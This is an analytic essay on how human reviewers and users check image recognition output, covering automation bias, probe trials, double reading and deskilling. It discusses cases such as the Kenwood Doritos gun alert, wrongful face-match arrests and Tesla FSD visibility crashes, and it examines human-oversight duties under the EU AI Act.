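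A more reliable component may also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more reliable component can still reduce the number of errors that get through. If its error rate falls from 5% to 1% while the share of errors that the reviewer accepts doubles from 40% to 80%, the share of images with an accepted error falls from 2% to 0.8%. But the reviewer now catches one error in five instead of three in five, so the system depends almost entirely on the component.

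### Choosing a face from a list of lookalikes

Face recognition results are particularly hard to review. The software compares a photograph with a large database and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces. A reviewer then decides which face, if any, belongs to the person in the photograph.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of possible matches from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than both groups.

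Reviewing the faces that the software returns is hard because the software has already removed the easy comparisons. It selects faces that resemble the photograph, so a wrong candidate is likely to be someone the reviewer could also mistake for the right person. A larger database makes this worse because it probably contains closer lookalikes. Multiplying the software's error rate by the reviewer's would be especially misleading here if the reviewer's rate came from an ordinary face-matching test, which includes many pairs that look nothing alike.

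A label can sway people even when they compare only two faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked volunteers to rate how likely two photographs were to show the same person. Some volunteers first saw the pair labeled as the same person or different people, supposedly by a computer or another person. The label shifted their ratings by about one step on the scale, whichever source it was attributed to. Volunteers needed less evidence to agree with the label, though they were no worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. This bias is dangerous when a confirmed match can lead to an arrest.

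The passport officers' results suggest that practice alone isn't enough. One likely reason is that officers rarely find out when they were wrong. An officer who approves a fraudulent application may never learn that it was fraudulent.

### Judging before seeing the output

A partial remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the component's. Ziadeh and Knoche report that showing a recommendation first increases reliance on AI, while letting people form a view before consulting the AI can lead to more accurate decisions. Bad advice can still influence people who answer first. Some of the pathologists changed to a wrong answer even though they had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, and so did some of the cadets, who had answered moments before.

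The method also takes more time, and it only partly works with an alert queue. A reviewer who receives a picture from a gun detector already knows the software has detected something, even if the product hides the box and the score. To conceal the software's answer, the operator would have to mix in pictures that raised no alert. This would give the reviewer more work, but a few of those pictures might contain something the software had missed.

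### Showing uncertainty

Telling reviewers how far to trust an output works only if the information is right and they respond to it. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as tested, but the description made almost no difference to the public. It also didn't indicate whether a particular piece of advice was correct, because the researchers randomly assigned both the description and the correctness of the advice.

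A confidence score for each image could be more useful. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020) found that such scores helped people judge when to trust a model but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. Participants were predicting people's incomes and knew little that the model didn't. A reviewer who can see what a component has misread should gain more from knowing where to look. But a score doesn't help reviewers find errors the model makes with high confidence, which deferral also misses.

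### Inserting known test cases

Airports in many countries insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. This measures how well the screener performs and may reduce misses by making targets seem less rare.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the second effect with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. The researchers then added 50 displays with feedback. All 50 contained a T for about half the students, and 25 did for the others. Both groups found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making Ts seem more common, and that the feedback alone didn't explain the benefit.

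Chen and Howe had less success. They gave each searcher half as many ordinary images and filled the freed time with known targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They compared this with having two people search every image, at the same total workload. Searchers given the known targets found more targets but also raised more false alarms, so there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with a target from those without. The experiments were small, with 14 initial searchers in each.

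Letting through more false alarms could be harmful in the gun example. If test cases cut the reviewer's misses from 20% to 5% but doubled the share of false alarms that got through from 1% to 2%, the system would report 94% of guns instead of 79% but would also cause ten more wrongful call-outs for every real gun. Making 10% of the queue real or staged guns would take about 110 staged images for every 1,000 alerts, and the operator would have to make sure that none of them reached the police.

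The inserted cases also have to resemble the real targets. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, people who searched for both Ts and Os improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Chen and Howe describe an earlier study in which putting a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Staged pictures of handguns may therefore do little to help reviewers find rifles, and no one can stage examples of a kind of failure that hasn't been discovered.

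### Adding an independent reader

A second reviewer's effect depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table continues the example of one real gun in 10 million sightings. Each reviewer passes 1% of false alarms and rejects 5% of real alerts, and their errors are unrelated.

| Rule | Wrongful call-outs | Real guns reported |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 94% |
| Two reviewers, both must confirm | 0.1 | 89% |
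| Two reviewers, either can confirm | 20 | 99% |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 0.3 | 98% |

With two reviewers, the operator has to choose between fewer wrongful call-outs and fewer missed guns, and only adding a third reviewer improves both. Breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria uses a third reviewer, according to Chen and Howe.

Real reviewers' errors are correlated, however. Chen and Howe cite a study in which, when one of two searchers missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on double reading inconclusive, because one experiment found that it reduced misses of rare targets and another found that it didn't. The second reader should at least work without seeing the first reader's decision, because a colleague's answer can sway people just as a machine's can.

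Several simpler remedies have failed in experiments to eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Becker and colleagues list making people wait before answering, showing them which parts of a picture they haven't looked at yet, and splitting the picture in half.

Of the four main remedies, having reviewers judge the image before they see the system's output has the best support for protecting against wrong suggestions, and inserting test cases has the best support for reducing missed rare targets. There is little evidence for either from people who check camera alerts for a living. Inserted test cases also let the operator measure how often reviewers reject real targets, which an employer would otherwise have to guess.

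### Losing the skill to check

All of these remedies depend on reviewers still being able to judge an image without help, and that ability may fade with disuse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and software can mark suspicious ones on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

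This is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the period was short. But the study compared different patients at different times, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost the ability to recognise adenomas or had only got used to waiting for the software to mark them, which might be easier to reverse.

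The risk for new reviewers is that they may never acquire the skill. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, argued in an editorial on the British mammography experiment that hospitals should prepare residents and young radiologists with particular care. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the least experienced readers followed the wrong suggestions most often.

Regular work without AI would probably help to maintain the skill, and it would let employers measure any loss. But they would need many cases to do so. The Polish study used 1,443 examinations to detect a fall of six percentage points. A team that reads a few dozen images a month without AI could lose as much skill and not notice for years.

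## Human review in schools, policing and shops

Experiments on reviewers mostly measure how one person judges a picture, but in a real organisation several people handle the same picture, and a correct judgement has to reach whoever is about to act. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on October 20, 2025, officials cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes, but armed police still came and detained four teenagers over a bag of Doritos.

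### The Kenwood alert

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with three friends for a ride home after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. The students sued in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that they put the alert's confidence at 90% in their complaint.

Omnilert's own staff looked at the picture first. They review alerts above a set threshold before school security receives them (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). A company spokesman told Griffin (2025) that the team "verified" the image because it closely resembled a gun, and that most people would still see a gun in it. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. The company declined to share it, so outsiders can't judge how hard it was to interpret.

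Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of the events that followed, except the dispatch time, which comes from the complaint.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The district receives the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
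| 7:21 | The police send officers (alleged) |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to an inquiry by Maryland's inspector general for education. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the picture. The inquiry found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that she noticed that message only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

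The students describe her role differently. They allege she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent a screenshot to the school's police officer. Their lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that she "overrode" the cancellation, which suggests she knew about it. No court has ruled on this. On either account, she could still open the original alert after her colleagues had dismissed it.

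It is also unclear what she should have done. Two days after the incident, Griffin described her call to the school's police officer as following protocol. The district later said it expects administrators to work directly with its central security office. It told investigators it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but had no attendance records to confirm this.

The police also had the correct information, because their own liaison had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the responding officers had not seen the cancellation, and they had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. The complaint says they handcuffed and searched all four students and found no weapon.

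### Fewer recipients or faster warnings

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations. According to *Omnilert*, a web page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, they are also asking for damages and for a ban on the system until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

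Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told Griffin that "principals are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives. That claim is hard to compare with Baltimore County's record, because Charles County is smaller and Stoddard may not count an alert about a toy gun as false.

Sending principals only validated alerts would probably have prevented the police response at Kenwood. But it would also have delayed the warning by up to two minutes, and the student at Antioch High School fired ten shots in 17 seconds, according to Undark. A district could instead send the first alert to everyone but let only the security office call the police, and replace the picture with a cancellation notice once the office dismisses the alert. The principal could still move students away from a possible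 gunman without being able to start an armed response by mistake.

Investigators also concluded that the software was not biased against Allen, who is Black, on the grounds that it looks at objects and ignores race and gender. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Allen's grandfather disagrees. The investigators' reasoning doesn't rule out bias, because a detector that receives no information about race can still raise more false alarms for one group, for example if it has trouble telling a dark object from a dark-skinned hand in poor light. Investigators would need to compare false alarm rates between groups, and news accounts of the inquiry don't mention such a comparison.

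### What the alert figures mean

Omnilert first told CBS News that its system had "operated as designed" (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*), and the superintendent at the time agreed that it had done its job by sending people an alert to check. In November 2026 the company apologised for what the students went through. It still argued that the software should send anything that could be a gun for review, because missing a real one is the worst outcome. It also said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

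The cost argument is sound, but it doesn't explain why Omnilert's own reviewers passed the picture on as verified. It also assumes that a cancelled alert does no harm, but the one at Kenwood did.

Engel says that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. If he is right, each of its 165 schools gets one about every two weeks, which is enough to make staff expect alerts to be false. But there are at least 7,000 cameras, so each camera produces a false positive only once every 19 months or more. An engineer who looks at the rate per camera can therefore consider the detector very reliable even though a principal, who sees every alert at a school, finds it very unreliable.

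WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit treats the official figure, that fewer than 1% of the county's alerts required the police, as meaning that more than 99% were false positives. But an alert that doesn't require the police isn't necessarily a false positive. A detector that flags a realistic toy has arguably worked correctly, even if a call to the child's parents is enough. Police also respond to some alerts that don't involve a gun. In a second incident in the county in 2025, they went to Parkville High after an AI alert and found no threat, according to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025).

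ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. The figure doesn't show how many were real, how many alerts the company's reviewers dismissed, or how many guns it missed. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented school shootings.

Schools in neighbouring Baltimore City use a different technology, entry scanners, which give staff many alerts but find very few weapons. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of the 14,000 morning entries checked each day set off an alert, or roughly 4,200. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next. The school system regards them as a deterrent, which would explain why they find so few weapons, but it is also possible that few people would bring weapons anyway.

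### A clarinet in Florida

ZeroEyes' reviewers have more direct power than Omnilert's. When a ZeroEyes analyst confirms an alert, the company notifies the school or the police without a district office first deciding whether the picture warrants a response. In December 2025 its system flagged a student with a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school went into a code red lockdown and the police responded.

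Jacobs concludes that the human check apparently failed. But ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that the company didn't think it had made an error, and that sending the police was better than not sending them. The principal seemed to hold the student partly responsible, since she asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

The analyst was wrong if the question was "Is this a gun?", but may have followed the company's policy correctly if it was "Could this be a gun?" That policy is reasonable for a first reviewer whose decision someone else will check, but it is riskier when a confirmed alert goes straight to the police.

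Seminole County's school district pays $250,000 for the service. The district would not disclose whether the system has ever stopped a real threat, so parents can't weigh the lockdown against any benefit.

### From a candidate list to an arrest

In police face recognition, the reviewer normally has hours or days to check the software's output. An analyst picks a candidate from the list the software returns, and a detective should then look for other evidence before making an arrest.

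*Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Hill, 2020) describes what was probably the first publicly known case in the United States of a wrongful arrest based on a faulty facial recognition match. After a thief took watches from a shop in Detroit, an examiner used a frame from the security video to search a database of 49 million photographs. The examiner's report named Robert Williams, with a warning that the match was only a lead and not probable cause for an arrest. Detroit police then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. The contractor picked Williams, and police arrested him outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

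The police had carried out a second check, but it was another comparison with the same poor video. A line-up is weak evidence after a face search even if the witness was there, because the software has chosen the suspect for looking like the culprit. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all leads are right and that a witness picks the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If witnesses pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time, the chance that a suspect they pick is guilty is

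$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 86\%.$$

If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike and witnesses pick him 40% of the time, the chance falls to 60%. A detective who treats this as an ordinary line-up would be much too confident. The passport officers in the face-matching experiment had the same difficulty with their candidate lists.

Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone, or put a person in a line-up without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The second rule more directly addresses what went wrong in his case, because the detective had not relied on the match alone.

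MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025), in *Arrested by AI*, an investigation for The Washington Post, counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches. They also found 15 police departments that had arrested people after such matches without independent evidence, often against their own policies. Police had skipped basic checks, such as looking into alibis and comparing physical features.

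Later cases follow the same pattern. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face search, and the victim picked him from a line-up. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and that his phone's location put him elsewhere. Prosecutors dropped the case. Police could have checked his height in minutes, without comparing faces.

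Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail accused of bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Local reports in 2026 said a detective had compared her driving licence and social media pictures with the suspect and found them similar. Bank records later showed she had been in Tennessee. As in Detroit, the police checked one resemblance against another when they needed a different kind of evidence.

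### What the police gain

Police argue that face recognition solves crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote in *How Facial Recognition Makes You Safer* (2019) that detectives had requested 7,024 face searches in 2018, which produced 1,851 possible matches and led to 998 arrests. These figures show that detectives found the tool useful, but not how many of those arrested were guilty or how many the police would have found anyway.

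Hoan Ton-That, then head of the face recognition company Clearview AI, told the BBC in 2023 that wrongful arrests were caused by poor policing. The known cases partly support this, since simple checks would have cleared several of the people arrested. But his company sells to those police departments, and a supplier that knows its customers skip checks should account for that when it describes how safe its product is.

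London's Metropolitan Police use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and an officer decides whether to stop someone. The force reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, and ten false alerts from more than three million faces. This record is much better than that of the school gun detectors. Officers can also ask for identification on the spot, which resolves many errors before an arrest. But the figures come from the force itself and don't include people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed.

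### Review labour in Amazon's shops

Reviewers can also do much of the work of a product that customers think is automatic. In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave, and the system calculates the bill using cameras and shelf sensors. The Information reported in 2024 that about 700 of every 1,000 sales had needed human review in 2022, compared with Amazon's internal target of 20 to 50. It also reported that more than 1,000 people in India reviewed sales and labelled video for training.

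Amazon disputed this account of what the reviewers did and how many there were. It said its staff mostly label shopping data to improve the system, and check only the small minority of visits where the software can't determine the purchases with confidence. It also denied that people watch shoppers live to produce receipts. Amazon did not publish its own figure for the share of visits reviewed, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

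If the reported figures are right, Amazon needed at least 14 times as much review as it had planned. That would matter to a shop comparing the system's cost with that of cashiers, but it doesn't mean the review worked badly. Conditions for human review are much better in a shop than during a school gun alert. The reviewer can replay the video, nobody is in danger, and a mistake involves a small sum that the customer can ask to have refunded.

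The arrangement makes the software hard to judge, because a customer who gets a correct receipt can't tell whether the software was right or a person corrected it. Buyers of the software would need to ask for the error rates before and after review, and the number of reviews per 1,000 sales.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

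- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The principal at Kenwood had little training, and the district's safety staff had authority over the alert but not over everyone who received it.

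Remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, is subject to a stricter rule. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. The exemption therefore extends to policing, where a wrong match is most likely to put someone in jail. A separate provision bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a face search of recorded footage.

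A second reviewer also adds less protection if both reviewers see the same lookalike. The rule would work better if one of them looked for evidence unrelated to the face, such as the suspect's height or location.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July moved the dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Neither a school gun detector that only looks for objects nor a checkout-free shop clearly fits any use on the list. So even in Europe, Article 14 might not have covered a case like Kenwood.

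### Do such duties legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. The requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame from the agency and the supplier to the person who failed to catch the error. Before an agency could adopt an algorithm, Green would make it justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

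The evidence on automation bias and rare targets supports his view of what people can do. ZeroEyes' defence of the clarinet alert also fits his concern, since a human check that nobody measures helped sell the system but gave little protection.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that, without such duties, the same system would often run with no reviewer. At Kenwood, the district's safety staff recognised the false alarm within two minutes. Police still came, but without reviewers nobody would have cancelled the alert. Article 14 is also only one of the Act's requirements, alongside rules on accuracy, testing and data, so a provider can't comply just by adding a reviewer to a bad component. A written duty also gives injured people something specific to sue over.

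Both sides could accept Green's demand for evidence. A law that requires a reviewer could also require the operator to publish how many wrong outputs the reviewer stops, measured by inserting test cases. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no such measure.

### Where each check failed

The cases differ in whether a reviewer was wrong, was right but ignored, or never had a chance to decide.

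| Case | What happened to the check |
|---|---|
| Kenwood, Omnilert's staff | Wrong: they passed on the picture as a gun |
| Kenwood, district safety staff | Right but ignored: they cancelled the alert, but police still came |
| Lawton Chiles, ZeroEyes' analyst | Wrong about the object, though perhaps within company policy |
| Robert Williams, security contractor | Wrong: the contractor picked him from a line-up |
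| Robert Williams, police examiner | Right but ignored: the report warned that the match was only a lead |
| Arrests without independent evidence | Absent: nobody made the check that policy required |
| Antioch High School | Absent: the software raised no alert for anyone to review |

Better pictures, more time and regular test cases might help the reviewers who were wrong. They would not have helped the district staff at Kenwood, who needed a way to stop everyone else from acting on the alert. A judge could address the arrests made without independent evidence by refusing a warrant unless the police explain how they identified the suspect and what other evidence they have. At Antioch, the system sent no alert, so even a perfect reviewer with full authority over the police would have had nothing to review.

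## Users as the last check

Most image recognition products have no reviewers. The output goes straight to users, and the supplier relies on them to ignore mistakes. This works surprisingly well for many products, even when the recognition component is wrong far more often than a school or hospital would accept.

### Why photo search gets away with its errors

Nearly half a billion people search their pictures in Google Photos every month, according to Google. Apps differ in the details, but a search for "dog" generally has four steps:

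1. When the user adds a photograph, a component processes it once and stores the result, either as labels with scores or as a list of numbers that represents the content.
2. The user types "dog", and the app converts the word into the same form.
3. The app ranks the photographs by how well they match the word and drops those below a cut-off.
4. It shows the rest as a grid of small pictures.

Suppose a user has 10,000 photographs, 200 of which show a dog, and the app returns 190 pictures, of which 160 are right. Its precision is 84% and its recall is 80%. At half a second per picture, the user can check all 190 in about a minute and a half and skip the 30 wrong ones. But the app also missed 40 pictures of dogs. To find them, the user would have to look through the other 9,810 photographs, which would take 82 minutes at the same speed.

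Whether users notice a missing picture depends on why they are searching. Someone looking for one particular picture knows it exists, so they can try other words or, in Google's newer Ask Photos feature, press the "Redo" button described in Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*. Someone collecting every picture of a grandmother for her funeral has no such sign that one is missing and will probably think they have found them all.

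Showing several results makes the component's errors matter less. If each result has a chance $p$ of being what the user wants, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ results is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Even when $p$ is only 40%, five independent results include at least one right one 92% of the time. Real results are less independent, since an album often contains ten nearly identical pictures of the same wrong thing. Plant identification apps use the same idea. Flora Incognita gives one suggestion when its confidence is high, several when its best score is between 0.2 and 0.7, and none below 0.2, according to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*. A longer list helps only if the user can recognise the right answer on it.

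### The label that Google removed

A couple of months after Google released its Photos app in May 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023) describes the incident.

Alciné easily saw that the label was wrong. But it repeated an old racist insult, and it harmed him as soon as he read it.

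Google couldn't rely on such errors being too rare for users to see, either. With half a billion people searching each month, an error that only one in ten million saw would still reach 50 people a month.

Google responded by blocking the app from identifying gorillas at all. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) describes a New York Times test eight years later, which used 44 images of people, animals and objects. The app found the cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the images showed primates. Apple's photo app couldn't find gorillas either. Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* says the block was still in place nearly a decade after the incident, but this is weaker evidence than a search anyone can repeat.

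The block prevents a rare false label, but the app now misses every gorilla. This is a sensible exchange, since scrolling to find a zoo picture is a minor inconvenience. It is less satisfactory as a permanent solution because it suppresses a word and may leave the network's underlying error uncorrected. Outsiders also can't find out whether newer networks still make the mistake, because the label never appears. Google could block the word only because it controlled which labels the app displayed, whereas a model that describes pictures in free text can insult someone in words that nobody thought to block.

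### Descriptions for people who cannot see the picture

A blind user can't compare a description with the picture, so they can't catch errors at a glance the way a photo search user can. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues first observed six blind and visually impaired people reading automatic captions of pictures in tweets. When a caption didn't fit the tweet, participants tended to trust it and invent details to reconcile the two.

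In a second experiment, with 100 blind and visually impaired people online, the researchers varied the wording of the captions. Captions that stressed the chance of being wrong made people more likely to blame the caption for a mismatch, while captions that stressed the chance of being right made them more likely to assume that some detail was missing. But the wording can only help when something in the context looks odd, because a plausible wrong caption gives the reader no reason to doubt it.

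People who use these tools every day have developed ways to check them. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 people in the United States, 25 of them totally blind, who used visual assistance apps at least weekly. Each brought three examples from their own use. They described four main strategies:

- trying the app on familiar things, where a mistake does no harm;
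- using touch and other senses;
- asking a sighted person, though only for some tasks;
- comparing the answers of several apps or devices.

These interviews explain how people check, but they can't show how many errors people catch. The researchers also recruited frequent users through a national organisation of blind people, so anyone who had given up on the apps was missing from the sample.

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites a study in which blind and low-vision people used a prototype to identify common foods such as cans and bags of chips. They noticed only half of its mistakes, even after repeated attempts, possibly because the items had similar shapes and sizes, which would make them hard to tell apart by touch.

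Users may also be unable to tell that a photograph is poor. *It's trained by non-disabled people* tested vision-language models on 1,859 product pictures taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model was correct on about 98% of the clear pictures, but only about 75% of those with problems such as blur or bad framing. A blind person can't see the blur and retake the picture, as a sighted person would, so they have to rely on the app to report it.

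Comparing answers works better if the software does it for the user. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), 15 blind and low-vision people read descriptions that showed where several answers from vision-language models differed. They identified unreliable claims 4.9 times as often as they did with a single description, and 14 of the 15 preferred seeing the differences. The improvement is large, but the sample is very small, and the method doesn't help with errors that the models share.

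Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about confidence scores. Some thought scores would save time by letting them discard weak results quickly, but others felt that listening to another number would interrupt what they were doing. Touch may be a better way to help users doubt the AI when it is wrong. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites work on ImageExplorer, which let blind people explore an image in layers by touch. Its users became more sceptical of the AI's errors than people who read the AI's captions.

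### Plants and mushrooms

Identification apps put some sighted users in a similar position. Someone who needs an app to name a flower can see the flower but may not be able to tell whether the name is right.

A wrong name from a plant identification app does most people no harm, but it can be fatal for someone who plans to eat the plant. *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications ability to identify herbaceous plants* cites a test of three apps on 17 toxic plants, in which Plant Net identified eight and Plant Snap only one. With so few plants, Plant Net's true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 72%, but even 72% would be far too low for a forager. The apps may have improved since the test.

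An app would need to be extremely accurate to be safe for this purpose. If only 1% of the mushrooms that it labels edible are poisonous, someone who eats 100 different finds with that label has a 63% chance of eating at least one poisonous mushroom.

A 2026 medical review, *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, says mushroom apps are not accurate enough for safe real-world use and warns that false reassurance can delay people from seeking medical help. ANSES, the French food safety agency, advises against eating a mushroom identified only by a phone app. Users have plenty of time to get a second opinion before eating, but the first symptoms of poisoning by amatoxins, the toxins in death caps, usually appear at least six hours after the meal.

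Good reviews don't show that an app is safe. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* lists mushroom apps that in 2021 had more than a million downloads and ratings above four stars out of five. A user who photographs a mushroom and leaves it there never learns whether the app named it correctly. Someone who eats the mushroom and stays healthy may give the app five stars even if it mistook one edible species for another.

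A list of several suggestions can be useful if the user treats it cautiously. When it includes both an edible and a deadly species, the safe choice is to assume the mushroom is the deadly one. This rule fails when the mushroom is deadly but its species isn't on the list. One of the apps, Picture Mushroom, sells checks by an expert but otherwise has no reviewer.

### How many seconds a driver has

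A driver may recognise an error but have no time to correct it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles on how drivers take back control. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. The table compares their figures with those from two other studies and shows how far a car travels in that time at 108 km/h.

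| Measure | Seconds | Distance at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before leaving the lane, two cars tested | 0.47 and 0.56 | 14 and 17 m |
| Average takeover time, 520 cases from the literature | 2.72 | 82 m |
| Warning time that researchers suggest | 5 to 15 | 150 to 450 m |
| Time after takeover until steering and speed are steady | 8 to 10 | 240 to 300 m |

The takeover figures come from Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. The two short warnings are from real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, and the last row is from simulator experiments by Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*.

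Averages also understate the problem, because the study means behind the 2.72 seconds run from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and some drivers take much longer than the average. Even an average driver needs more than takeover time. If a stationary car blocks the lane and the driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the distance needed is

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 30 \times 2.72 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 146 \text{ metres.}$$

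At 108 km/h, the car covers that distance in just under five seconds. A warning half a second before impact is far too late.

Most of these experiments concern cars that drive themselves within limits and ask the driver to take over. The systems in most private cars only assist, so the driver has to watch the road and step in without being asked. An attentive driver may therefore react sooner than the table suggests, though an inattentive one may not react at all. Drivers have even less time when the component detects something that isn't there, as with the ghost braking that worried SMIRK's developers.

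### Cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the main current example of a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether that software works.

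NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the warning software, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

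In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they had to step in. In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility and how long before it alerts the driver and disengages. Engineers could compare those intervals with measured takeover times. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the questions.

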